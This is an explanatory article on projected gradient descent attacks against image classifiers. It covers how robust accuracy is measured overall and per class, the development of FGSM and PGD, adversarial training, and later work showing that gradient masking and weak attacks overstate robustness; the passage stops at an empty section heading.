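# Projected gradient descent attacks and the measurement of a model's robustness class by class

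## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and its breakdown by class

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels of a cat picture can make a network that had classified it correctly misclassify it as a dog, although a person still sees the same cat. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. According to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups independently worked out in 2013 how to construct such pictures for neural networks using gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches in many small steps for a change that causes an error, later became the standard method. Researchers use it to test classifiers and to train them to resist attack.

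The result of a test with adversarial examples is usually given as a single percentage, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This overall accuracy often averages over classes with very different accuracies, and the size of the measured differences depends partly on the attack.

### Scores, loss and gradient

For each picture a classifier computes one number per class, called the class's score or logit. The class with the highest score is the answer. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. With z(c) for the score of class c and a sum running over all classes k:

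p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k))

Suppose there are three classes, and a picture of a cat gets scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for ship. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. The cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how badly the network did on a picture, is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Here it is −ln p(cat), or about 0.35. If a small change to the picture moves the scores to 1.4 for cat and 1.6 for dog, the probability of cat drops to 0.43, the loss rises to 0.84, and the network now answers "dog".

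A higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. If the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to cat and 0.30 to each of the other two classes, the loss is 0.92, higher than in the case just described, but the answer is still "cat".

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to those parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input picture instead. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attacker's task as finding, among all permitted changes δ to a picture x with true class y, one that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y).

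### Which changes count as small

An attack is only meaningful if δ is limited, since otherwise an attacker could replace the image with a picture of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if the network misclassifies it and its distance from the original x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The definition assumes that a change this small does not alter the true class.

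The distance between two images depends on the norm used to measure it. The infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny colour pictures used in most of the research, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public ranking of robust classifiers, sets the budget at 8/255 in the infinity norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the first budget lets every stored value change by up to 8.

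The two budgets permit different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. A change of 0.5 to a single value just fits the Euclidean budget but is almost sixteen times the 8/255 allowed by the other. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

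One can also ask for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. Each class occupies a region in the space of all possible images, and the decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores tie. For an image that the network classifies correctly, the distance to this boundary is the size of the smallest change that can alter the answer, and the image is breakable when that distance is within the budget.

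Attacks differ in their aim and in what the attacker knows. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class chosen beforehand. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole network and can compute its gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and observe the scores or final answers, or prepare adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they carry over. Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting because resistance to an attacker who knows everything implies resistance to one who knows less. Carlini and colleagues add that the reverse does not hold.

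### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change. A picture made of 3,072 numbers has too many permitted changes to check one by one, and computing the share exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it impractical for large ones. Researchers therefore run an attack and measure the share of all test pictures that the network still classifies correctly, as Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) define it in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. Researchers commonly call this measured figure robust accuracy too, and name the attack, as in "robust accuracy under PGD".

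The measured figure can be too high and cannot be too low. When an attack succeeds, the altered picture is there to inspect, and the matter is closed. When it fails, either no damaging change exists within the budget or one exists and the search missed it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) makes the point in so many words: a failed attack cannot guarantee that the permitted region is free of adversarial examples. In symbols, for a given set of test pictures,

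robust accuracy under attack A = truly robust share + share missed by A

and the last term is never negative. An attack that did nothing at all would "measure" a robust accuracy equal to the network's ordinary accuracy.

The share of adversarial examples that an attack misses can be very large. Croce and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, lowered the figure to 18.5%. They then ran one of the four, a black-box attack, from 30 starting points instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.4%. All three figures are valid upper limits on the defence's true robust accuracy, which may be even lower than 7.4%. NIST remarks that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against relatively weak attackers and then broken by more powerful attacks.

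Running several attacks helps if their results are combined picture by picture. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) gives a toy case with two pictures and two attacks, each of which breaks a different picture. Each attack alone gives an error rate of 50%, but counting a picture as broken if any attack breaks it gives the true rate of 100%. In general, the combined rate is still only a lower bound on the true error rate, though a tighter one than a single attack gives.

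Setting a lower limit on the truly robust share of pictures requires certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer on a given picture. The limit is the share of pictures that are both classified correctly and certified at the budget. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their ranking because they often understate robustness badly, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

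### The same figure for each class

CIFAR-10 is convenient for a breakdown by class. It contains 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes: plane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test pictures from each class.

Per-class robust accuracy is robust accuracy computed over the pictures of one true class. The lowest of the ten values is the worst-class robust accuracy, and the class gap is the highest minus the lowest, in percentage points. Because the classes are of equal size, overall robust accuracy is the average of the ten values. An average of 50% can come from ten classes at 50%, or from nine at 54% and one at 14%. *GF-Score* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that real gaps can exceed 30 points.

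In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use the example of a self-driving car to explain why differences in robustness between classes matter. A vision system with high average robustness is dangerous if it is weak on the class "human". They also point out that an attacker can concentrate on the weak class. But an attacker often cannot choose the true class. Someone who wants a car to miss a pedestrian, for example, has to work with a picture of a pedestrian, however robust that class is. The average is the right summary only if attacks, and the harm they do, are spread evenly over the classes. Carlini and colleagues mention malware detection as a case where they clearly are not, since a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

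The upper-limit principle also applies to each class separately and to the worst-class figure, since the lowest of ten upper limits cannot be below the lowest of the ten true values. It does not apply to the gap between classes. For example, if 40% of one class and 30% of another are truly robust, the true gap is 10 points. If an attack fails to find existing adversarial examples for a further 2% of the first class and 12% of the second, the measured robust accuracy is 42% for both, with no gap. If the missed shares are swapped, the measured figures are 52% and 32%, a gap of 20 points. A weak attack can therefore make a network look more or less even across classes than it is, and a reader cannot tell which has happened from the reported percentages.

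Chance adds a smaller error. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about three points either way with 1,000 pictures in a class, ten with 100, and fourteen with 50. The lowest of many noisy class accuracies also tends to understate that class's true accuracy. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) accordingly reports the single worst class for CIFAR-10 but the average over the worst tenth of classes for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have only 100 and 50 test pictures per class.

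### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Robust accuracy counts every picture of a class, including those that the network got wrong before anyone touched them. The attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues define it for untargeted attacks, leaves those out. It is the share of initially correct pictures that the attack turns into errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, state how the two are related when the attacker leaves the already wrong pictures alone:

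accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered pictures. If it differs between two classes, the two measures can put the classes in opposite orders, as in this invented example with 1,000 pictures per class:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 950 | 700 |
| Broken by the attack | 475 | 280 |
| Right after the attack | 475 | 420 |
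| Accuracy under attack | 47.5% | 42.0% |
| Attack success rate | 50.0% | 40.0% |

Class B has lower accuracy under attack, but class A has a higher attack success rate. The rankings differ because accuracy under attack measures how often the model is right during an attack, while attack success rate measures how many of its previously correct answers the attack makes wrong. Even if the success rate were 40% for both classes, accuracy under attack would be 57% for A and 42% for B, and the 15-point gap would come entirely from mistakes the model makes without an attack.

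*RobustBlack* (2024) prefers the success rate for comparing whole models because robust accuracy mixes clean performance with robustness. The two measures are guaranteed to add up to 100% only if a model's clean accuracy is 100%, and robust models fall short of that. Dong and colleagues tested two well-known CIFAR-10 networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images), and these classified 87.3% and 84.9% of the clean test images correctly.

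"Attack success rate" can refer to different measures in different papers. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calculates it over all pictures, as do Dong and colleagues for targeted attacks. The denominator is worth checking before comparing one paper's weakest class with another's.

A good part of any real gap in robust accuracy between classes seems to arise because some classes are harder to classify even without an attack. In the robust CIFAR-10 models that Croce and colleagues compared, classes with low clean accuracy generally had low robust accuracy too. The exception was deer, whose accuracy fell sharply under infinity-norm attacks but not under Euclidean ones.

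## How projected gradient descent works and how it became the standard attack, 2014 to 2017

PGD grew out of an attack that takes a single step. The first methods for finding adversarial examples in neural networks solved a slow optimisation problem for every picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, needed only one gradient computation. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

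x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and the sign function turns each entry into +1 or −1. Every pixel value moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

### The linearity argument

The justification for FGSM starts from a simple linear model, in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x. Changing the pixel values by δ changes the score by w · δ. If no pixel value can change by more than ε, the score drops most when each one moves by ε against the sign of its weight. The drop is then ε · m · n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute value of the weights. It grows with n, so larger images allow a larger drop even if ε stays the same.

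For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072. With weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score drops by about 0.96. That would nearly wipe out the cat's lead in the earlier example, where cat had a score of 2.0 and dog 1.0. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only about 0.017, because most of the contributions cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave much the same way, since their designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. They tested the attack on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25. FGSM finds exactly the worst permitted change for a linear model such as logistic regression. The error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s was 1.6% before the attack and 99% after it. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4%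 of the FGSM pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM's success is weaker evidence for the linear explanation than it seems. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise directly by computing how networks behave along straight lines through the space of images. It found that the original image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions, and that the networks were more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. Linearity is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. If the loss surface curves between the original image and the edge of the budget, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss near the edge, so it helps to recompute the gradient along the way.

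### Repeating the step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the FGSM rule many times with a small step, clipping the image back into the permitted range after each one. They called this the basic iterative method. They used a step of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. A budget of ε = 8 therefore gets ten steps, two more than it takes to reach the edge of the range. They chose the number of steps by rough judgement, partly to limit the computation.

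The comparison used all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget made little further difference until ε reached 32. The iterated attack lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every budget below 48.

Projected gradient descent is a much older method from constrained optimisation. It takes a gradient step and, if that leads outside the permitted set, moves to the nearest point in the set. The attack maximises the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is the same as minimising the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the iterated FGSM is essentially this method, and they started it from a random point within the budget instead of the original picture.

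Sources have never quite agreed on whether PGD includes a random start. Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, distinguish PGD from iterated FGSM by its random start. But the lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, start PGD at the original image. A result labelled "PGD-20" therefore comes from a 20-step attack that may or may not have used a random start.

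### The update and its settings

Each step of PGD under the infinity norm follows one rule:

x(t+1) = Proj[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y))]

At each step, the attack computes the gradient at the current picture x(t), moves every pixel value by the step size α, and projects the result back into the permitted set.

Raw gradients are usually far too small to use directly. On MNIST, Liu and Tsang found most entries between 0.00001 and 0.0001, while one grey level is about 0.004. Taking the sign moves every pixel by the same useful amount, and it is also the best step if the loss is locally linear. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) derived the best step for several norms. Under the infinity norm it is the sign of the gradient, and under the Euclidean norm it is the gradient divided by its length. Euclidean PGD therefore uses the second.

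Keeping only the gradient's sign throws away information, since a pixel with a huge influence on the loss moves no further than one with almost none. Liu and Tsang restored some of it by rounding the rescaled gradient to whole numbers instead of to ±1. Against a robust MNIST network, this reduced the lowest accuracy in five runs of 200 steps only slightly, from 92.56% to 92.17%.

Under the infinity norm, projection clips each pixel value, so values above x + ε become x + ε and values below x − ε become x − ε. Under the Euclidean norm, projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that. For example, a change of (0.30, 0.40) has length 0.50, so with ε = 0.25 it becomes (0.15, 0.20). This rescaling preserves the direction of the change, which clipping usually alters.

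The result must still be a valid image, so the attack also clips every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. A white pixel at 1.0, for example, can only get darker. This matters a good deal on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to black or white and so can use only about half of the range the budget allows. The clipping never takes a pixel outside the budget, because it only moves values towards the original.

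The step size multiplied by the number of steps limits how far a pixel can move. A pixel that starts at its original value needs to move ε to reach the edge of the permitted range, but one that starts at random may begin at the opposite edge and need to move 2ε. Larger steps cover the distance sooner, but the sign step does not shrink near a peak, so a pixel whose best value lies inside the range can end up moving back and forth across that value. Smaller steps are more precise, but the attack needs more of them, and each requires one gradient computation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a still common setting of 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget ε, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range twice.

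The loss usually has many local maxima, and the starting point influences which one the attack reaches. Researchers therefore often restart PGD from several random points and combine the runs picture by picture, as they would combine different attacks. Durgule uses three starts. Computation grows in proportion to the number of starts, so 20 starts of 100 steps take 2,000 gradient computations per picture.

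### An example with two pixels

In a two-pixel example, pixels a and b both start at 0.50, with a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.04. The loss, up to a constant, is (a − 0.55) · b. Raising a always raises the loss, but raising b lowers it while a is below 0.55 and raises it once a is above 0.55, so the gradient signs for (a, b) are (+, −) at first and (+, +) later.

FGSM looks at the gradient once, at the start, and goes straight to (0.60, 0.40), where the loss is 0.020. PGD, here without a random start so that the two are comparable, takes this path:

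| Step | Signs used | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.025 |
| 1 | (+, −) | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.005 |
| 2 | (+, −) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.013 |
| 3 | (+, +) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.023 |
| 4 | (+, +) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 5 | (+, +) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.027 |
| 6 | (+, +) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.029 |
| 7 | (+, +) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

At step 3 the rule would put a at 0.62, and the projection returns it to 0.60. The same happens to b at step 7. After moving b the wrong way for two steps, PGD ends at (0.60, 0.60), where the loss is highest in the permitted square.

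Suppose the network's answer changes when the loss passes 0.028. For this picture, FGSM and five-step PGD fail to change the answer, but six-step PGD succeeds. The network is the same in all three tests, yet a table of results would list the picture as robust in two of them.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

An attack that is fast enough can also be used for adversarial training, which replaces some or all of the training pictures with attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean pictures and the loss on FGSM pictures. The error rate under FGSM on MNIST fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left error rates of 86% to 90%.

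In 2015 two groups described this kind of training as a contest between two optimisations: Huang and colleagues, and Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*. Mądry and colleagues made the same formula the centre of their paper:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures. In practice, PGD runs against the current network for each batch of pictures, and training then updates the parameters once on the results. With seven PGD steps, each batch needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. The average loss gives every picture equal weight whatever its class, and from 2021 onwards researchers altered the training attack to favour weak classes.

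A small value of this formula is a guarantee, because if the true maximum of the loss for a picture is low enough, no permitted change to the picture can make the model misclassify it. But PGD may miss the true maximum, so training with it reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. How much protection that gives depends on how good the attack is.

Training a network on a one-step attack can leave it vulnerable to the iterated version of the same attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network on a one-step attack that pushes each picture towards the class the network thinks least likely. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the network was 73.9% accurate, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Against the iterated version, it was only 1.5% accurate, compared with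 0.7% for the ordinary network. They also tried training on iterated attacks, but saw no benefit and wondered whether much larger networks were necessary.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained that a network can achieve a low loss on one-step attacks in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss surface can bend so sharply around each picture that the gradient there points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. The training formula does not distinguish between the two. The second is a case of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead an attack even though changes that would fool the network exist.

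In their test on the same ImageNet network, the one-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of the pictures. When they spent half of the budget on a random move before computing the gradient, the errors rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random move reached 58.3%. Near the original picture, this network's own gradient was worse than a random direction, which is a good reason to start PGD at a random point. However, adding a random start to one-step training does not make a network resistant to PGD. An MNIST network that they trained on the randomised one-step attack resisted that attack more than 90% of the time but kept only 18.0% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

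The worst change to a picture depends on the parameters θ, so it is not obvious that one can find that change, hold it fixed and then take an ordinary gradient step on θ for the outer minimisation. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, permits this under certain conditions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neural networks violate them, because the loss is not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They relied on their experiments, in which the loss on attacked training pictures fell steadily.

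Later papers differ on how much this matters. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply but reports that the training works well anyway. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) raises more concern, because people usually stop the inner attack early and a poor solution to the inner maximization can mislead the parameter update.

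Even when the attack finds a true maximum, a correct gradient step on the resulting loss can also make the network less robust. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes an argument for this by Latorre and colleagues, which starts from pictures with several equally harmful changes. Suppose a picture has two, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two parameters are (1, 2) and (1, −1). A step of −0.1 times the first gradient lowers the first loss by about 0.5 but raises the second by about 0.1, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step that reduced only the first parameter would have lowered both losses. This example does not show that the problem is common, and PGD training plainly does produce resistance that ordinary training does not.

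### The experiments of 2017

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers against PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. This is a very large budget, though the digits remain legible. The network classified 98.8% of clean test pictures correctly and 95.6% under FGSM. Under PGD the figure depended on how hard they searched:

| PGD on MNIST | 1 start | 20 starts |
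|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Forty steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.4, so an attack that starts at a random point cannot always cross the permitted range, which can be as wide as 0.6. That may be part of why 100 steps did better.

For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network ten times wider than the standard version and a budget of 8/255. The training attack took seven steps of 2/255. The test attacks used the same step size, with seven or twenty steps. They trained copies of the network in three ways and reported accuracy on all 10,000 test pictures:

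| Training on | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM pictures | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 pictures | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

In the middle row, the FGSM-trained network looks almost perfectly robust when tested only with FGSM, but PGD fools it on every picture. The network is even more accurate on FGSM-attacked pictures than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change, and they believed a network can learn to recognise the simple pattern this leaves in the picture and infer the label from it.

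PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 3.5% to 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory", which seems fair, since the network misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

The size of the network also affected the results. The ordinary, narrower CIFAR-10 network reached 79.4% accuracy on clean pictures and 43.7% under PGD-20 after the same training. On MNIST, very small networks that could learn the digits with ordinary training gave the same answer for every picture when trained with PGD. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a boundary that stays some distance from every picture is more complicated than one that only separates the classes, and that representing it takes a larger network.

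Finding the maximum of a neural network's loss should be very hard in general, because the loss surface has many peaks and an attack can get stuck on a low one. In their most influential experiment, Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this problem was for PGD. They took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points, continuing until the loss stopped rising.

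The final losses for a given picture clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though they were much lower for the latter. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted range, and the loss dipped along the line between any two end points, so the runs had found many separate peaks of about the same height.

This is good evidence that one more run of PGD will rarely find a much higher loss, but weaker evidence that no much higher loss exists, because all 100,000 runs followed the same rule on the same loss function and could all have missed it. The test also covered only five pictures. Even when the losses cluster tightly, more runs can still lower the measured robust accuracy, because a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the network's answer, as in the two-pixel example. In the MNIST table, going from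 one start to twenty at 40 steps lowered the network's accuracy by 2.8 points.

### The claim that PGD covers all gradient attacks

Based on these results, Mądry and colleagues suggested that "robustness against the PGD adversary yields robustness against all first-order adversaries". A first-order adversary uses only the loss and its gradients, and not, for instance, information about curvature.

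PGD reaches peaks in the loss of about the same height wherever it starts. Any other gradient attack climbs the same surface with the same local information, so it should not be expected to reach much higher peaks. If a network's loss stays low at the peaks PGD finds, it should also stay low at the points other gradient attacks find. Because almost all large-scale optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, a network that resists PGD would resist every kind of attack known at the time, and black-box attackers should do even worse against it.

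Their other test results were consistent with this. They ran PGD on a margin loss, which compares the score of the true class only with that of its strongest rival. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 46.8% under 30 steps of this attack, slightly above the 45.8% under PGD-20 on the usual loss. Its accuracy was 64.2% on adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network.

They stated the claim more cautiously than some who cited them. They conjectured that gradient attacks would not find *significantly* better maxima. They said that isolated, much higher peaks might exist, and that their experiments showed only that such peaks are hard to find with gradients. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it, even though one with unlimited power could. The claim also assumes a fixed set of permitted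 changes, here a budget in the infinity norm, and a network large enough to learn from PGD. Their evidence for the clustering came from runs that continued until the loss levelled off, which seven steps do not ensure.

Others soon repeated the claim without some of these conditions. Liu and Tsang wrote in 2020, without qualification, that a network trained with PGD is robust to any first-order attack. Their own results fit the more cautious claim better. On an MNIST network from the same laboratory, PGD with 50 starts left an accuracy of 89.49%, and their gradient attack with as many starts left 88.35%. On other networks, other attacks from 2018 onwards reduced accuracy much further below the level PGD left.

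By then PGD was the default attack. Mądry and colleagues had published their code and invited others to break their networks in a public challenge, which gave researchers a common target. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (March 2018) called PGD training the standard baseline and extended it to ImageNet using 53 machines in parallel. Lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues from the same month call PGD the canonical way to generate adversarial examples and strongly discourage using FGSM for attack or defence.

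The 2017 paper reports every accuracy as an average over the ten classes. The only hint of differences between classes is in an appendix, where Mądry and colleagues inspected the last layer of their robust MNIST networks. That layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each class's score. In two networks trained from different random starting parameters, the biases differed considerably across the ten digits and followed a similar pattern. Mądry and colleagues thought it plausible that certain classes are especially vulnerable to attack and that the networks had learned to predict them less readily.

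## Stronger attacks show that PGD overstates robustness, 2018 onwards

In February 2018, eight months after Mądry and colleagues proposed PGD as a substitute for every gradient attack, two papers re-tested recent defences and found that most had little or no robustness. The defences had scored well because their designers had tested them with attacks that could not find the input changes that caused errors. Adversarial training with PGD kept almost all of its measured robustness in both papers. Later attacks lowered its score by a few points, while other defences lost thirty points or more.

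### Masked gradients

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) had already warned that weak attacks can make a model look robust. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, and existing attacks failed against it. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the large scores that these networks feed into softmax. Once they scaled the scores down and made two other small changes, their attack made the network assign 96.4% of MNIST digits to a chosen wrong class, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

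Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without certificates. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

Some of these defences contain an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. As the pixel value rises, the row stays constant and then jumps, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged to get its output, but substituted a smooth function for the encoding when they computed the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had a claimed accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10.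 Their attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding.

Other defences add randomness. One resizes and pads each picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed on one run may be wrong for the next. Averaging the gradient over many random draws solves this, and it reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. PixelDefend, a third design, first runs a long clean-up procedure on each picture, and the gradient vanishes as it passes back through those steps. Using a substitute gradient cut its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

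In most of these cases the attack was still PGD. Athalye and colleagues had only repaired the gradient it followed.

They also listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some pictures.
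- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

None of these signs could appear if the gradient attack were working properly. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should never be the stronger of the two. Yet it was stronger in the tests that thermometer encoding's own designers ran, which is the second sign. Accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on images prepared using a different network.

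Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the signs may not cover every case. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), researchers nevertheless began to treat them as a sufficient test, which the paper showed they are not. Any one of the signs indicates a problem, but a defence may have the problem without showing any of them.

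### An attack as a stand-in for the worst case

The other paper of that month, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* by Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), described the problem more generally. It defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the part of the worst-case loss that the attack fails to find. If the loss counts errors, obscurity is the share of all pictures that can be broken but that the attack misses. A designer who keeps whatever scores well against one attack may be increasing obscurity without improving robustness.

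To estimate obscurity, they needed an attack that works without gradients, so they used SPSA. It shifts every pixel value slightly up or down at random, measures the loss, measures it again with the shifts reversed, and estimates the slope from the difference. It averages many such estimates before each step. SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to below 10% in their version of the test. Ordinary PGD was enough to reduce the accuracy of a denoising defence that had won a public competition from 75% to 0%. Its designers had attacked the classifier without the denoiser, then passed the resulting images through both.

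SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, leaving accuracy at 51% compared with 47% for PGD. It broke only 0.2% of pictures that PGD had not. Uesato and colleagues took this as further evidence, though "far from conclusive", that PGD is close to the best possible attack on differentiable classifiers. The result supports PGD, but it doesn't show that an attack stronger than SPSA would also find little that PGD missed.

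### More steps and more starts

In the cases so far, the fault lay mostly in how people had used gradients. Later in 2018, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, showed that standard PGD, run exactly as usual on a fully differentiable network, could be wrong by more than sixty points. They tested two cheap defences from *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar scores to pairs of unaltered pictures, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. The MNIST results, on 1,000 test digits with a budget of 0.3, were:

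| Network | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of 0.2 | The same, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| PGD adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the settings from Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments. The last column requires two million gradient computations per image, more than most researchers would consider using.

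Plots of the loss around individual digits had many separate peaks. With ten classes, a loss above −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, guarantees a wrong answer, because the true class has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. For some digits, the attack passed that loss only if it happened to start in the right place. The tight clustering of final losses that Mądry and colleagues saw in 2017 was evidently a property of their ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and does not hold for every network.

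The full method, adversarial logit pairing, also compares each picture with its attacked version. Its inventors had reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD, up from 1.5%. Mosbach and colleagues tested a model the inventors had adjusted for Tiny ImageNet, and an attack with 400 larger steps and 100 starts lowered its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. They found some real robustness in other versions, especially those that included adversarial training, but much less than the original paper claimed.

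### A badly set step size

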